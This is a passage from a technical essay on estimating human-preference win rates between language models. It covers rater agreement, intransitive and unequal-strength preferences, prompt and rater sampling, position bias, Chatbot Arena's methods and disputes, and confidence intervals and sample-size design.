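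A rater who has no preference and picks at random contributes one half to the win rate on average, which is right for someone who doesn't care. Answers that depend on wording or order are worse, because the win rate then depends on how the evaluator set up the study.

Removing inconsistent raters can change both the results and the population they describe. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so, the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They take this as evidence that current practice treats noise as signal. But most user populations include people who waver, so a win rate that excludes them describes a different group. Dropping weak preferences also changes what a win rate measures. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its model only on "much better" judgements, which makes sense when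 training a predictor, but a win rate computed that way would ignore every mild preference.

Repeated labels can miss differences in how raters interpret a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, and both may be consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoided having to define the word by asking which answer the rater would rather receive.

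### What agreement rates mean

Reported rates of agreement between raters have long been well below 100%. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) reported that researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The InstructGPT paper reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who labelled its training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not. Two raters would agree 73% of the time if, for every pair of responses, 84% of raters preferred one response and 16% preferred the other.

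Wu's raters agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, 56.1% of the time, compared with the 63% agreement between researchers and raters reported with the dataset.

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare because some agreement happens by chance. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a task where one of two labels applies 95% of the time. Two raters who assign labels at random in those proportions agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. A chance-corrected coefficient has the form

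(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend such coefficients over raw percentages in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. They suggest Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for more raters who all judge every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when different raters judge different items.

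How reliable raters appear can depend heavily on the measure used. Haldar and Hockenmaier examined 761 comparisons, each with at least two human ratings, from MT-bench, a set of two-turn conversations. They report an accuracy of 0.827 between humans but an alpha of 0.478, and conclude that chance agreement inflates accuracy. This explains part of the gap. The two figures would differ even without a correction for chance, because their accuracy measures agreement with the majority vote, which is usually easier to match than one other person's vote.

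In pairwise comparisons, the same choices can produce different chance-corrected agreement coefficients, because the amount of chance agreement depends on how the evaluator codes the labels. Suppose raters independently prefer model A's response with probability 0.9 on every prompt, so two raters agree 82% of the time. If the labels record which model won, chance agreement is also 82%, and the coefficient is 0. Now suppose the labels record whether the left or the right response won. If A appears on each side half the time, and both raters see the same arrangement, chance agreement is 50% and the coefficient is 0.64.

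A coefficient of 0 means that raters show no agreement beyond chance about which prompts A does better on. It does not cast doubt on whether A is better overall. Published comparisons should therefore report the raw agreement, the coefficient and the coding.

Low agreement can also mean that the responses are close. Two raters agree on a pair with probability p*² + (1 − p*)², which is 50% when p* is one half, however carefully they read. The win rate doesn't measure agreement, since a score of 0.5 can come from even splits on every pair (50% agreement) or from unanimous choices that favour each model on half the pairs (100% agreement).

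*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare pairs of research ideas and allowed ties. Raters gave the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, with an uncertainty interval from 30% to 58%, but they gave opposite verdicts only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one rater saw a difference and the other called a tie. Most disagreements were therefore about whether a pair was too close to call, so the low agreement rate doesn't by itself show that the raters were careless.

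An evaluator can check for carelessness by including some pairs in which one response is plainly worse or both are identical, as *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* did. If raters judge these pairs well but disagree on others, then probably either the responses are close or the raters' tastes differ. Having the same raters label the same pairs again can help separate these two causes, since people with firm but different tastes will make the same choices again.

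High agreement between raters doesn't guarantee a useful result either. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers whose rules for rating violence on television were so detailed that their raters agreed very well. But the ratings put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

Raters can also agree more within their own group than with another group. On SummEval, a benchmark in which people score summaries from 1 to 5, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 among crowdworkers, and between about 0.40 and 0.80 among experts for the qualities reported. It was at most 0.247 between experts and crowdworkers. Replacing crowdworkers with experts might raise agreement, but the results would then reflect experts' preferences.

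### Intransitive choices

Kenneth May tested transitivity in 1954 by asking 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first partner was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students gave circular answers. A student who always chose the partner who was better on two of the three qualities would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Someone who compares chatbot answers on accuracy, brevity and tone could have circular preferences for the same reason.

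Amos Tversky produced cycles in people's choices between gambles in 1969. He arranged the gambles so that the prize fell slightly from one to the next while the chance of winning rose slightly. People tended to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the chances looked much the same. They tended to choose the better odds when comparing gambles at opposite ends, where the difference in chances was obvious. Tversky had picked his eight participants from a larger group because they showed this tendency in a preliminary test, so the experiment shows that cycles can occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

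Later work weakened the evidence. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation for only one of the eight participants. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection, that a person's choices can form a cycle on average even if their preferences are transitive at every moment. If the three raters from the earlier cycle were one person in three equally frequent moods, that person would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A two-thirds of the time each.

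Changing moods can explain only some intransitive patterns of choice. Any ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if a rater always chooses according to some ranking, the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2. Probabilities of two-thirds each reach that limit, while 0.8 each, a total of 2.4, would require preferences that are intransitive even at a single moment. Regenwetter and colleagues ran a version of Tversky's experiment and found that their participants' choices were largely compatible with changing but transitive preferences.

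The evidence for circular tastes is therefore weaker than the early studies made it seem, though gambles are far simpler than long texts. Circular tastes don't matter for a win rate between two models, because a rater who has them still chooses one of the two responses, and that choice counts like any other. They are a problem for reward models and rankings that give each item one score. Those methods would still have a problem if every rater were transitive, because the majority preferences of transitive raters can form a cycle.

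### When some raters care more than others

A label records which response a rater prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 60% of raters value response A at 6 out of 10 and response B at 5, while the other 40% value A at 1 and B at 9. If all raters pick the response they value more, A has a preference probability of 0.6, but its average value is 4.0, compared with 6.6 for B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a realistic example in which a company trains a chatbot to advise American school students on applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer other content. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but seriously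 harms the students who need the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call the users' income a hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Other hidden contexts could be the day of the week, a rater's momentary error or the rater's instructions. They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that it is preferred to another response, averaged over the possible responses.

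The reason is short. With unlimited data and all pairs equally common, the best-fitting scores s satisfy

Σ_b p*(a ≻ b) = Σ_b σ(s(a) − s(b))

for every response a. The left side is proportional to the Borda count of a. The right side increases with s(a) and is the same function for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

If the alternatives come from a policy μ instead of being equally common, the Borda count becomes p*(a ≻ μ|x), the chance that a beats a random response from μ. Reward learning then ranks responses by how well they do against the alternatives in the training data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, in which increasing the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated how three political groups valued the answer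 options to 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, and found that the Borda order could change with the sampling of alternatives for 306 of the questions. This is a problem for anyone who reads a fitted score as a property of the response alone, but not for an evaluator who names the comparator.

Hidden differences between raters are sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except for unusual distributions, reward learning ranks responses in the same order as their average value if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Ordinary random error can meet these conditions, but the Pell Grant case does not, because a minority departs far from the average on only one kind of response.

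A defender of win rates can reply that choices alone do not show how strongly raters prefer a response. Suppose the 40% who prefer B had valued it at 5.1 and A at 5.0. They would still have picked B, so the labels would be the same, but A would have the higher average value. No calculation on those labels can distinguish the two situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this for raters who always choose what they value more, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to raters whose choices are partly random. The objection therefore applies to every method that uses anonymous choices, and a win rate is at least not presented as a measure of average value.

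A rater's inconsistency could reveal how strongly they prefer one response to another. If raters follow a Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks B 99% of the time cares more than someone who picks it 60% of the time, so many repeated labels from the same person would show the difference. Typical studies collect one label per person and pair, which is too few to show it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyzes how large the resulting loss can be. It measures the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value of what a method selects, in the worst case over all populations.

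Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and a rater picks A over B with probability σ(5 × (value of A − value of B)). One fifth of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, and pick A 99.3% of the time. The others value A at 0 and B at 0.1, and pick A 37.8% of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half the comparisons, yet its average value is 0.20 against 0.08 for B. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but the probability of picking A cannot exceed 100%, so the win rate doesn't reflect most of that strength.

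Gölz and colleagues extend this to many responses that all beat each other half the time, where no method can find the valuable one. With one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

where β, which is 5 in the example, determines how reliably raters pick what they value more. For β = 5 this is about 2.5. Choosing the response with the highest Borda count can be worse, with a distortion that approaches at least β when β is large. The same result applies to a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena if we treat the models as the alternatives, so the model at the top may be far from the one that users value most on average.

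These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person and to measure value. With a method that served everyone the same mix of coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.28. Taking group membership into account reduced this to 1.08. An evaluator can apply the same idea by reporting win rates separately for important groups, which would have revealed the Pell Grant problem.

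The evaluator can also ask raters how strongly they prefer a response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their "much better" choices more often than their "slightly better" ones, which is weak evidence that these ratings are informative. But one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and adding up the ratings assumes that everyone means the same thing by them. Giving extra weight to strong preferences can also let the people with the most extreme views decide the result, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. A win rate weights every sampled choice equally, which is easy to defend for predicting choices but much harder to defend for judging how much good a model does.

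## Choosing the prompts, responses and raters

Expected preference is defined over a context distribution, two policies and a population of raters. In practice, an evaluator uses a set of prompts, a set of responses and the raters who agreed to judge them. If these don't represent the intended distribution, policies and population, the average label estimates a different quantity, and collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise without correcting the mismatch.

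### Prompts

Changing the mix of prompts can reverse a result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Chatbot Arena, simulate a model B that beats a model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. If a share t of the prompts is of the first kind, B's win rate is

0.9t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.7t,

which is above one half when t is more than 3/7, or about 43%. With t = 0.6, B wins 62% of comparisons. With t = 0.3, it wins 41%.

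A model's win rate can also vary widely between real tasks. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the site, compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. A program judged the responses and 30 prompts is a small sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap of 43 points.

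Evaluators usually get prompts from a fixed benchmark, from the logs of a real service or from visitors to a public site. A fixed benchmark gives every model the same prompts and lets other people repeat the comparison. But its context distribution is whatever its makers chose, and developers can train their models to do well on that benchmark.

A random sample of logged requests best represents what a service's users ask. Removing duplicates can make the sample less representative, because a question that a hundred people asked then counts no more than a question that one person asked. Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the prompts that the AI company Cohere received through Chatbot Arena cut their number by about 20%. Logs also leave out people who stopped using the service because it answered their kind of question badly.

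On a public site, visitors determine the context distribution. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts might not resemble professional use. The mix of prompts also changes over time. According to Singh and colleagues, prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Hacking* that someone can deliberately help a particular model by writing prompts in a language it handles well.

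A model's rank can depend on the language used. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. The votes come from a dataset that the site's operator collected between April and July 2025, described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The study ranked the models on all votes together and then separately for each language family. The top five models in the overall ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the family rankings. One of them, Grok-4, fell to 52nd place in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

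Some of this movement must be noise. Moondra and colleagues ranked models for any group with at least 50 votes, which is fewer than the number of models, and in some language families nobody had compared certain models with each other. However, grouping votes by language spread the models' scores out much more than random grouping did, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the movement.

Rankings for single task categories stayed close to the overall ranking. This is weaker evidence that tasks don't matter than it seems, because one prompt can belong to several categories, such as creative writing and real-world use, which tends to make their rankings similar. When Moondra and colleagues split the votes by both language and task, several groups, such as English coding and German creative writing, had a different model in first place. A company that serves German novelists should therefore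 test models on those novelists' prompts, whatever the overall ranking.

### Responses

The simplest sound procedure is to draw a prompt, have each model write a fresh response to it with the settings users will get, and show both responses to a rater. Both models must answer the same prompt, because otherwise a rater may prefer one response only because its prompt is more interesting.

The settings include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the temperature, and how long the model may reason before it answers. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) of Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, has separate entries for Claude Opus 5 at its "high" and "max" settings. It also lists one image generator separately for each company that hosts it.

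The tested policy sometimes differs from the one that users get. In April 2025, the site's operator said that Meta's entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was a version customised to appeal to human raters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the released version as a separate entry. The system prompt can cause a smaller difference. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which gives its rules as of April, allowed a model's provider to choose the system prompt for the test, but people who use the model elsewhere may have a different prompt or none.

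An evaluator can draw one response per prompt or several. Both methods estimate the same quantity if every prompt has the same total weight. If one prompt has ten pairs of responses and another has one, a plain average of the labels counts the first prompt ten times as much as the second.

Selecting responses can bias the comparison far more. Suppose a developer generates k responses to each prompt and submits the best, while the comparator submits its first attempt. If both use the same model and all raters agree on which response is best, each of the k + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best, so the developer wins with probability k/(k + 1). With four attempts, the developer would win 80% of the time even though the models are identical. This result is fair only if the deployed product also generates four responses and picks the best.

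Reusing a stored response is less serious but can still give a misleading score. In the earlier career-prompt example, the evaluated policy scored 0.56. If the evaluator saves one response from the comparator and always uses it, the score is 0.46 when the saved text is the short list and 0.66 when it is the five paragraphs. The two are equally likely, so the average is still 0.56. The errors tend to cancel over many prompts but may not over a few, and collecting more labels on the same saved texts won't remove them.

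Filtering responses also changes the policies being compared. Suppose a model refuses 10% of prompts and loses all of those comparisons, but wins 55% of the rest. Its win rate is 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5%. An evaluator who discards refusals as failed responses will report 55% and name the wrong winner.

Finally, the pairs may not come from any single behaviour policy. For example, an evaluator might compare a chatbot's first answers with the ones users get by pressing "regenerate". If half of all answers are good and users regenerate only the bad ones, the second answer is good half the time and wins. The rest of the time both answers are bad, and each is equally likely to be preferred. The second answer therefore wins 75% of comparisons, although the same model wrote both. The two responses are not independent draws, because the second exists only if the first was bad.

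Datasets that pool responses from several models have a similar problem if nobody recorded which model wrote each response. The average label then describes an unknown mixture of models. Researchers also can't reweight the responses later to represent a new model, because that requires knowing how likely the original model was to write each one.

### Raters

Different raters can produce different win rates from the same responses. Chiang and colleagues gave a random sample of comparisons involving GPT-4-Turbo to two graduate students, who served as experts. GPT-4-Turbo won more often with them than with the site's users:

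| Opponent | Site users | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Unlike the users, the experts were also told to check facts with a search engine, and they took three to five minutes per comparison. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement between users and experts to users who made mistakes or missed factual errors, so users given the same instructions might have agreed with the experts more often. The users' figures are the right ones for predicting what users choose, but the experts' figures are probably a better guide to which model gives correct answers.

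Another difference is that the site's users wrote the prompts themselves. The definition of expected preference uses a random member of the population as the rater, whatever the prompt. Suppose programmers make up a quarter of the population and ask all the coding questions. They prefer model A's answers 70% of the time, and everyone else would prefer them 40% of the time. Random raters would give A a win rate of 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 47.5% on coding, but the programmers would give it 70%. The 70% figure is usually more useful, since it comes from the people who wanted the answers. Arena's video leaderboards used to include votes from people who hadn't written the prompt, but since March 2026 only the prompt's author can vote.

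Paid raters usually judge other people's prompts, so the evaluator has to decide who judges what. Suppose one group compares A with C and another group compares B with C. If the first group likes long answers and C is terse, A could score 0.65 against C and B 0.50 even if A and B are the same model. A crossed design avoids this by giving each rater a mixture of model pairs and kinds of prompt. Each rater can judge just a subset of the comparisons, as long as the evaluator assigns them at random. Some exceptions are reasonable, such as giving medical prompts only to doctors, but the medical results then describe doctors' preferences.

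Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short tasks and a small pilot study. In the pilot, the evaluator checks whether raters disagree because the instructions were unclear or because their views differ. Kraus and Kroll also warn against rigid rules. If the instructions tell raters to choose the more accurate answer, the result measures which answer raters think is more accurate, which may not be the one they prefer.

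Raters should not know which model wrote which response, because a model's reputation could influence them. Arena reveals the names only after the vote. It also has a side-by-side mode where users pick the models by name, but those votes do not count towards the public rankings. Chiang and colleagues also removed conversations that mentioned a model or company by name. This protects the blinding but leaves out most questions such as "Who made you?"

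The choices offered to raters also affect the results. Without a tie button, raters who have no preference must still pick a response. This is harmless if they pick at random, but it biases the results if they tend to pick the longer response. Letting them skip the comparison has the same effect as leaving out ties. Some analysts create a similar gap after the votes are collected, as Moondra and colleagues did by excluding all "both bad" votes, which removes many of the prompts that both models failed.

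### Left and right

Raters may favour a response because of where it appears. Suppose they prefer A's response with probability p, and being on the left adds δ to the probability of either response. Then A wins with probability p + δ when it is on the left and p − δ when it is on the right. If a coin toss decides the placement, the average is

½(p + δ) + ½(p − δ) = p,

so the effect cancels. If A is always on the left, its win rate is p + δ. With p = 0.48 and δ = 0.05, the evaluator would report 53% and pick the wrong model. Placing each model on the left in exactly half the comparisons is slightly better than tossing a coin each time, because it rules out an uneven split by chance.

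Randomising which response appears on the left cancels position bias completely only if the bias is additive. Suppose that 10% of raters always choose the left response and the others ignore position. With random placement, those 10% have the same effect as raters who click at random, so a true win rate of 70% is measured as 68%.

Position effects are easy to measure. If responses are placed at random and the effect is additive, raters choose the left response with probability ½ + δ, so a left share of 53% means δ is about 0.03. In May 2026, Arena reported that its human voters favoured the model on the left in a new type of comparison, which starts in the middle of an ordinary chat with one model. Voters also favoured models from the organisation whose model wrote the earlier replies in the chat. Arena did not publish the size of either effect, but it now corrects for both by adding a term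 for each to its Bradley-Terry model. This correction works well if the effects are roughly constant on the log-odds scale.

### How public arenas collect comparisons

Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Visitors can type any prompt and continue the conversation before choosing A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The site picks the two models and changes how often it shows each one as other models join and leave, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of whether raters' standards change.

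Chiang and colleagues paired closely matched models more often, because telling them apart takes more votes. A model's raw win rate then depends on which opponents it faced. Suppose A and B each beat a weak model 80% of the time and a strong one 40% of the time. If A faces the weak model in three quarters of its comparisons and B faces it in one quarter, with the strong model making up the rest, A wins 70% overall and B wins 50%.

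The remedy is to divide each vote by the probability of showing that pair. Let P(a) be the probability of showing pair a, and let H be 1 if the first model wins and 0 otherwise. Each time a visitor votes, the pair contributes H/P(a) if the site showed it and 0 if it didn't. The average contribution is P(a) × E[H]/P(a) = E[H], which is the first model's true win rate against the second, however often the site shows the pair.

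Reweighting corrects for how often a pair of models appears, but it cannot supply votes on a pair that never appears or on prompts that a model never received. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, therefore goes too far in claiming that scores stay unbiased however the site sets the probability of showing each pair.

Removing models while the prompts are changing creates this gap. For models B and D from the start of this section, suppose that 90% of prompts are of the first kind in one year and 10% in the next. B beats D 83% of the time in the first year and 27% in the second, an average of 55%. If the site removes D after the first year, B's recorded win rate against D stays at 83%. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, removing D halfway through changed the order of all four models.

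Singh and colleagues found that by April 2025 the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of models with openly available weights. The site cannot show every model forever, but retiring models without notice makes it hard for readers to tell which scores are out of date. The current policy promises a public list of retired models.

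The most heated dispute is about private testing. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of them work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. A developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, because the highest of several noisy scores is on average too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so 17 points correspond to a win rate of about 52%.

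Arena correctly replied that the uncertainty intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who may keep the higher score can still benefit from noise. One simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested gains of 50 points or more, though Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

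A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for identical variants. With 3,000 votes each, the typical chance error is about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 variants would be rated about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum under the current policy, it would be rated about 25 points too high.

Real variants differ, so a developer who tests many of them will also find one that is truly better at pleasing Arena's voters. Arena considers this a benefit, because a benchmark should help people find the best model. The resulting score isn't inflated, but developers become harder to compare, since one who tested 27 variants had more chances to suit these prompts and voters than one who tested a single model.

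The current policy still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them. Arena marks the score of a model it tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. The new votes reduce the inflation caused by selecting a variant partly for its lucky early votes. If a score combines 1,000 votes from before the selection with 2,000 from after it, about a third of the inflation remains.

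Singh and colleagues also criticised the site for showing some developers' models more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest rate for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Reweighting can correct the scores for these unequal rates, but developers whose models appear more often also receive more of the site's prompts, which they can use for training.

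To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, varying only the share of Arena data. The win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a benchmark made from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an automated judge, so the gain on the live site is unknown. The experiment is still a good reason not to assume that a high win rate on Arena's prompts will carry over to other prompts.

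### What a report should state

For readers to know which quantity a win rate estimates, the report should state:

- where the prompts came from, when, in which languages and for which tasks, and which ones the evaluator removed;
- the exact version, system prompt and sampling settings of both models;
- how many responses each model wrote per prompt, and whether anyone selected, stored or discarded any;
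- who the raters were, what instructions they had, whether they wrote the prompts and whether they could tell which model was which;
- how the evaluator assigned comparisons to raters and responses to the left or right;
- which answers raters could give, and how ties, "both bad" votes and skipped comparisons counted;
- for a public arena, how it chose the pairs, how many variants each developer tested privately, and which models it has retired.

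## Computing the estimate, its uncertainty and the sample size

Once the labels are in, the evaluator estimates the win rate by averaging them. With labels L₁, …, Lₙ and ties scored as ½, the estimate is

p̂ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)/n.

Suppose the evaluator draws every prompt from ρ, every response from its policy and every rater from the population. A label on a given pair of responses has expected value q, the pair's preference probability. The average of q over prompts and responses is the win rate, p. Each label therefore has expected value p, so the average of the labels, p̂, is an unbiased estimate of p.

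The argument holds even if the labels are dependent, for example because five people judge the same pair or one person judges fifty pairs, as long as the number of labels a prompt receives doesn't depend on how raters answer. Dependence does affect how far p̂ is likely to be from p.

### Intervals for independent labels

If every label comes from a new prompt and a new rater, and there are no ties, the standard error of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual 95% interval is

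p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With 550 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 0.016 and the interval runs from 0.519 to 0.581. If the evaluator repeated the study many times with new prompts, responses and raters, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true win rate.

This normal interval breaks down in small or lopsided samples. For 19 wins out of 20, it runs from 0.85 to 1.05, and for 20 out of 20 it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids this by keeping every value of p that a test at the 5% level would not reject. With z = 1.96, its limits are

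[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

The Wilson interval is 0.76 to 0.99 for 19 wins out of 20, and 0.84 to 1 for 20 out of 20. For 550 out of 1,000, it agrees with the normal interval to within 0.001. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both the Wilson interval and the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and is usually a little wider.

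Both are for binary labels. If raters call a tie with probability t, the variance of one label falls from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p) − t/4, because a tie is scored ½ instead of 0 or 1. In the earlier example of 45% wins, 20% losses and 35% ties, the standard error for 1,000 labels is 0.012, compared with 0.015 for binary labels with the same mean. The normal interval accounts for this if it uses the labels' own standard deviation.

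Another common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and measures how much the estimate varies between them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested interval methods in simulations and warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

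### More prompts or more raters per prompt

An evaluator who can collect 1,000 labels could use 1,000 prompts with one rater each or 200 prompts with five. Suppose each of N prompts has one pair of responses, K raters judge each pair, and no rater judges more than one pair.

For a pair with preference probability q, each label has variance q(1 − q), so the mean of K labels has variance q(1 − q)/K around q. But q also varies from pair to pair. The variance of a pair's mean label is the variance of q plus the average variance around q,

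Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/K,

and averaging N independent pairs divides this by N:

Var(p̂) = Var(q)/N + E[q(1 − q)]/(NK).

Extra raters per prompt reduce only the second term, whereas extra prompts reduce both. If the mean is 0.55 and Var(q) = 0.04, so that q typically differs from the mean by 0.2, then E[q(1 − q)] = 0.55 − 0.55² − 0.04 = 0.2075. With 1,000 prompts and one rater each, the variance is (0.04 + 0.2075)/1,000 and the standard error is 0.016. With 200 prompts and five raters each, the variance is 0.04/200 + 0.2075/1,000 and the standard error is 0.020. The second design's 1,000 labels give only as much precision as about 610 independent labels. Even with unlimited raters, 200 prompts would give no more precision than about 1,240 independent labels.

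The cost of repeating prompts depends on Var(q), which an evaluator can estimate by having two people judge some of the pairs. For binary labels, if two raters agree with probability a, then

Var(q) = p(1 − p) − (1 − a)/2.

In the example, raters would agree only 58.5% of the time. The InstructGPT raters agreed about 73% of the time. With the same mean, that agreement rate would give a Var(q) of about 0.11. The table compares standard errors for 1,000 labels.

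| Design | Var(q) = 0.04 | Var(q) = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 rater each | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 200 prompts, 5 raters each | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 50 prompts, 20 raters each | 0.032 | 0.048 |

When raters agree more, a second label on the same pair adds less information, so it's more important to use new prompts.

One rater per pair is therefore best if labels are the only cost. If a new pair costs c times as much as a label, the best number of raters per pair is about

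K = √( c × E[q(1 − q)]/Var(q) ).

With c = 1, this is 2.3 in the first column and 1.1 in the second. Generating a response usually costs much less than paying a person to read it, but prompts from some sources, such as practising surgeons, may be scarce enough to justify several raters per prompt.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which had crowdworkers judge explanations of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to, found something similar when it compared designs by their expected error at a given cost. For most budgets, the best design used two raters per input with one method of combining the ratings and one rater per input with another method. The study used two raters per input and 90 inputs per neuron.

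### When the same raters judge many pairs

Most studies have far fewer raters than labels. Suppose 20 raters judge 50 pairs each, and all 1,000 pairs are different. Some raters like the evaluated model's style more than others do. A rater's leaning is the rate at which they would choose the model's responses, averaged over all prompts, minus the population's rate. If leanings have variance 0.01, a typical rater is about 10 percentage points above or below the population's rate.

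The 50 labels from one rater all share that rater's leaning, so it averages out over 20 raters, not over 1,000 labels. Of the total variance of 0.2475 per label, 0.01 comes from leanings and 0.2375 from everything else:

Var(p̂) = 0.01/20 + 0.2375/1,000 = 0.00074.

The standard error is 0.027, compared with 0.016 for independent labels. The interval around 0.55 now runs from 0.497 to 0.603, which includes 0.5, so the result is no longer significant. The interval should be slightly wider, because with only 20 raters 2.09 is a better multiplier than 1.96.

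These 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 340 independent ones. Collecting more labels from the same people hardly helps, because the standard error cannot fall below √(0.01/20) = 0.022. Recruiting more people helps a lot, and with 200 raters judging five pairs each, the standard error would be 0.017.

When raters judge many pairs and pairs also have several raters, the two effects add up. For a balanced design with N pairs, R raters and n labels,

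Var(p̂) = Var(q)/N + Var(leaning)/R + (remaining variance)/n.

With 200 pairs, 20 raters and 1,000 labels, this is 0.04/200 + 0.01/20 + 0.1975/1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.030.

The first two terms are there because the prompts and raters are samples. If a company cares only about the opinions of the 20 editors who took part, their leanings are part of what it wants to measure and the rater term drops out, but the result can't be extended to other editors. Similarly, the pair term drops out if someone wants to know only which of two fixed sets of 200 answers people prefer, but that result doesn't show how the models would do on other prompts.

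### Clustered errors and the two-way bootstrap

An evaluator doesn't need to know these variances in advance. If pairs have one label each, clustered standard errors account for repeated raters. For each rater, the evaluator adds up the differences between that rater's labels and p̂, then squares the total. Adding these squares, dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard error. If a rater's labels are independent, positive and negative differences tend to cancel, but a rater who leans towards one model will have a large total.

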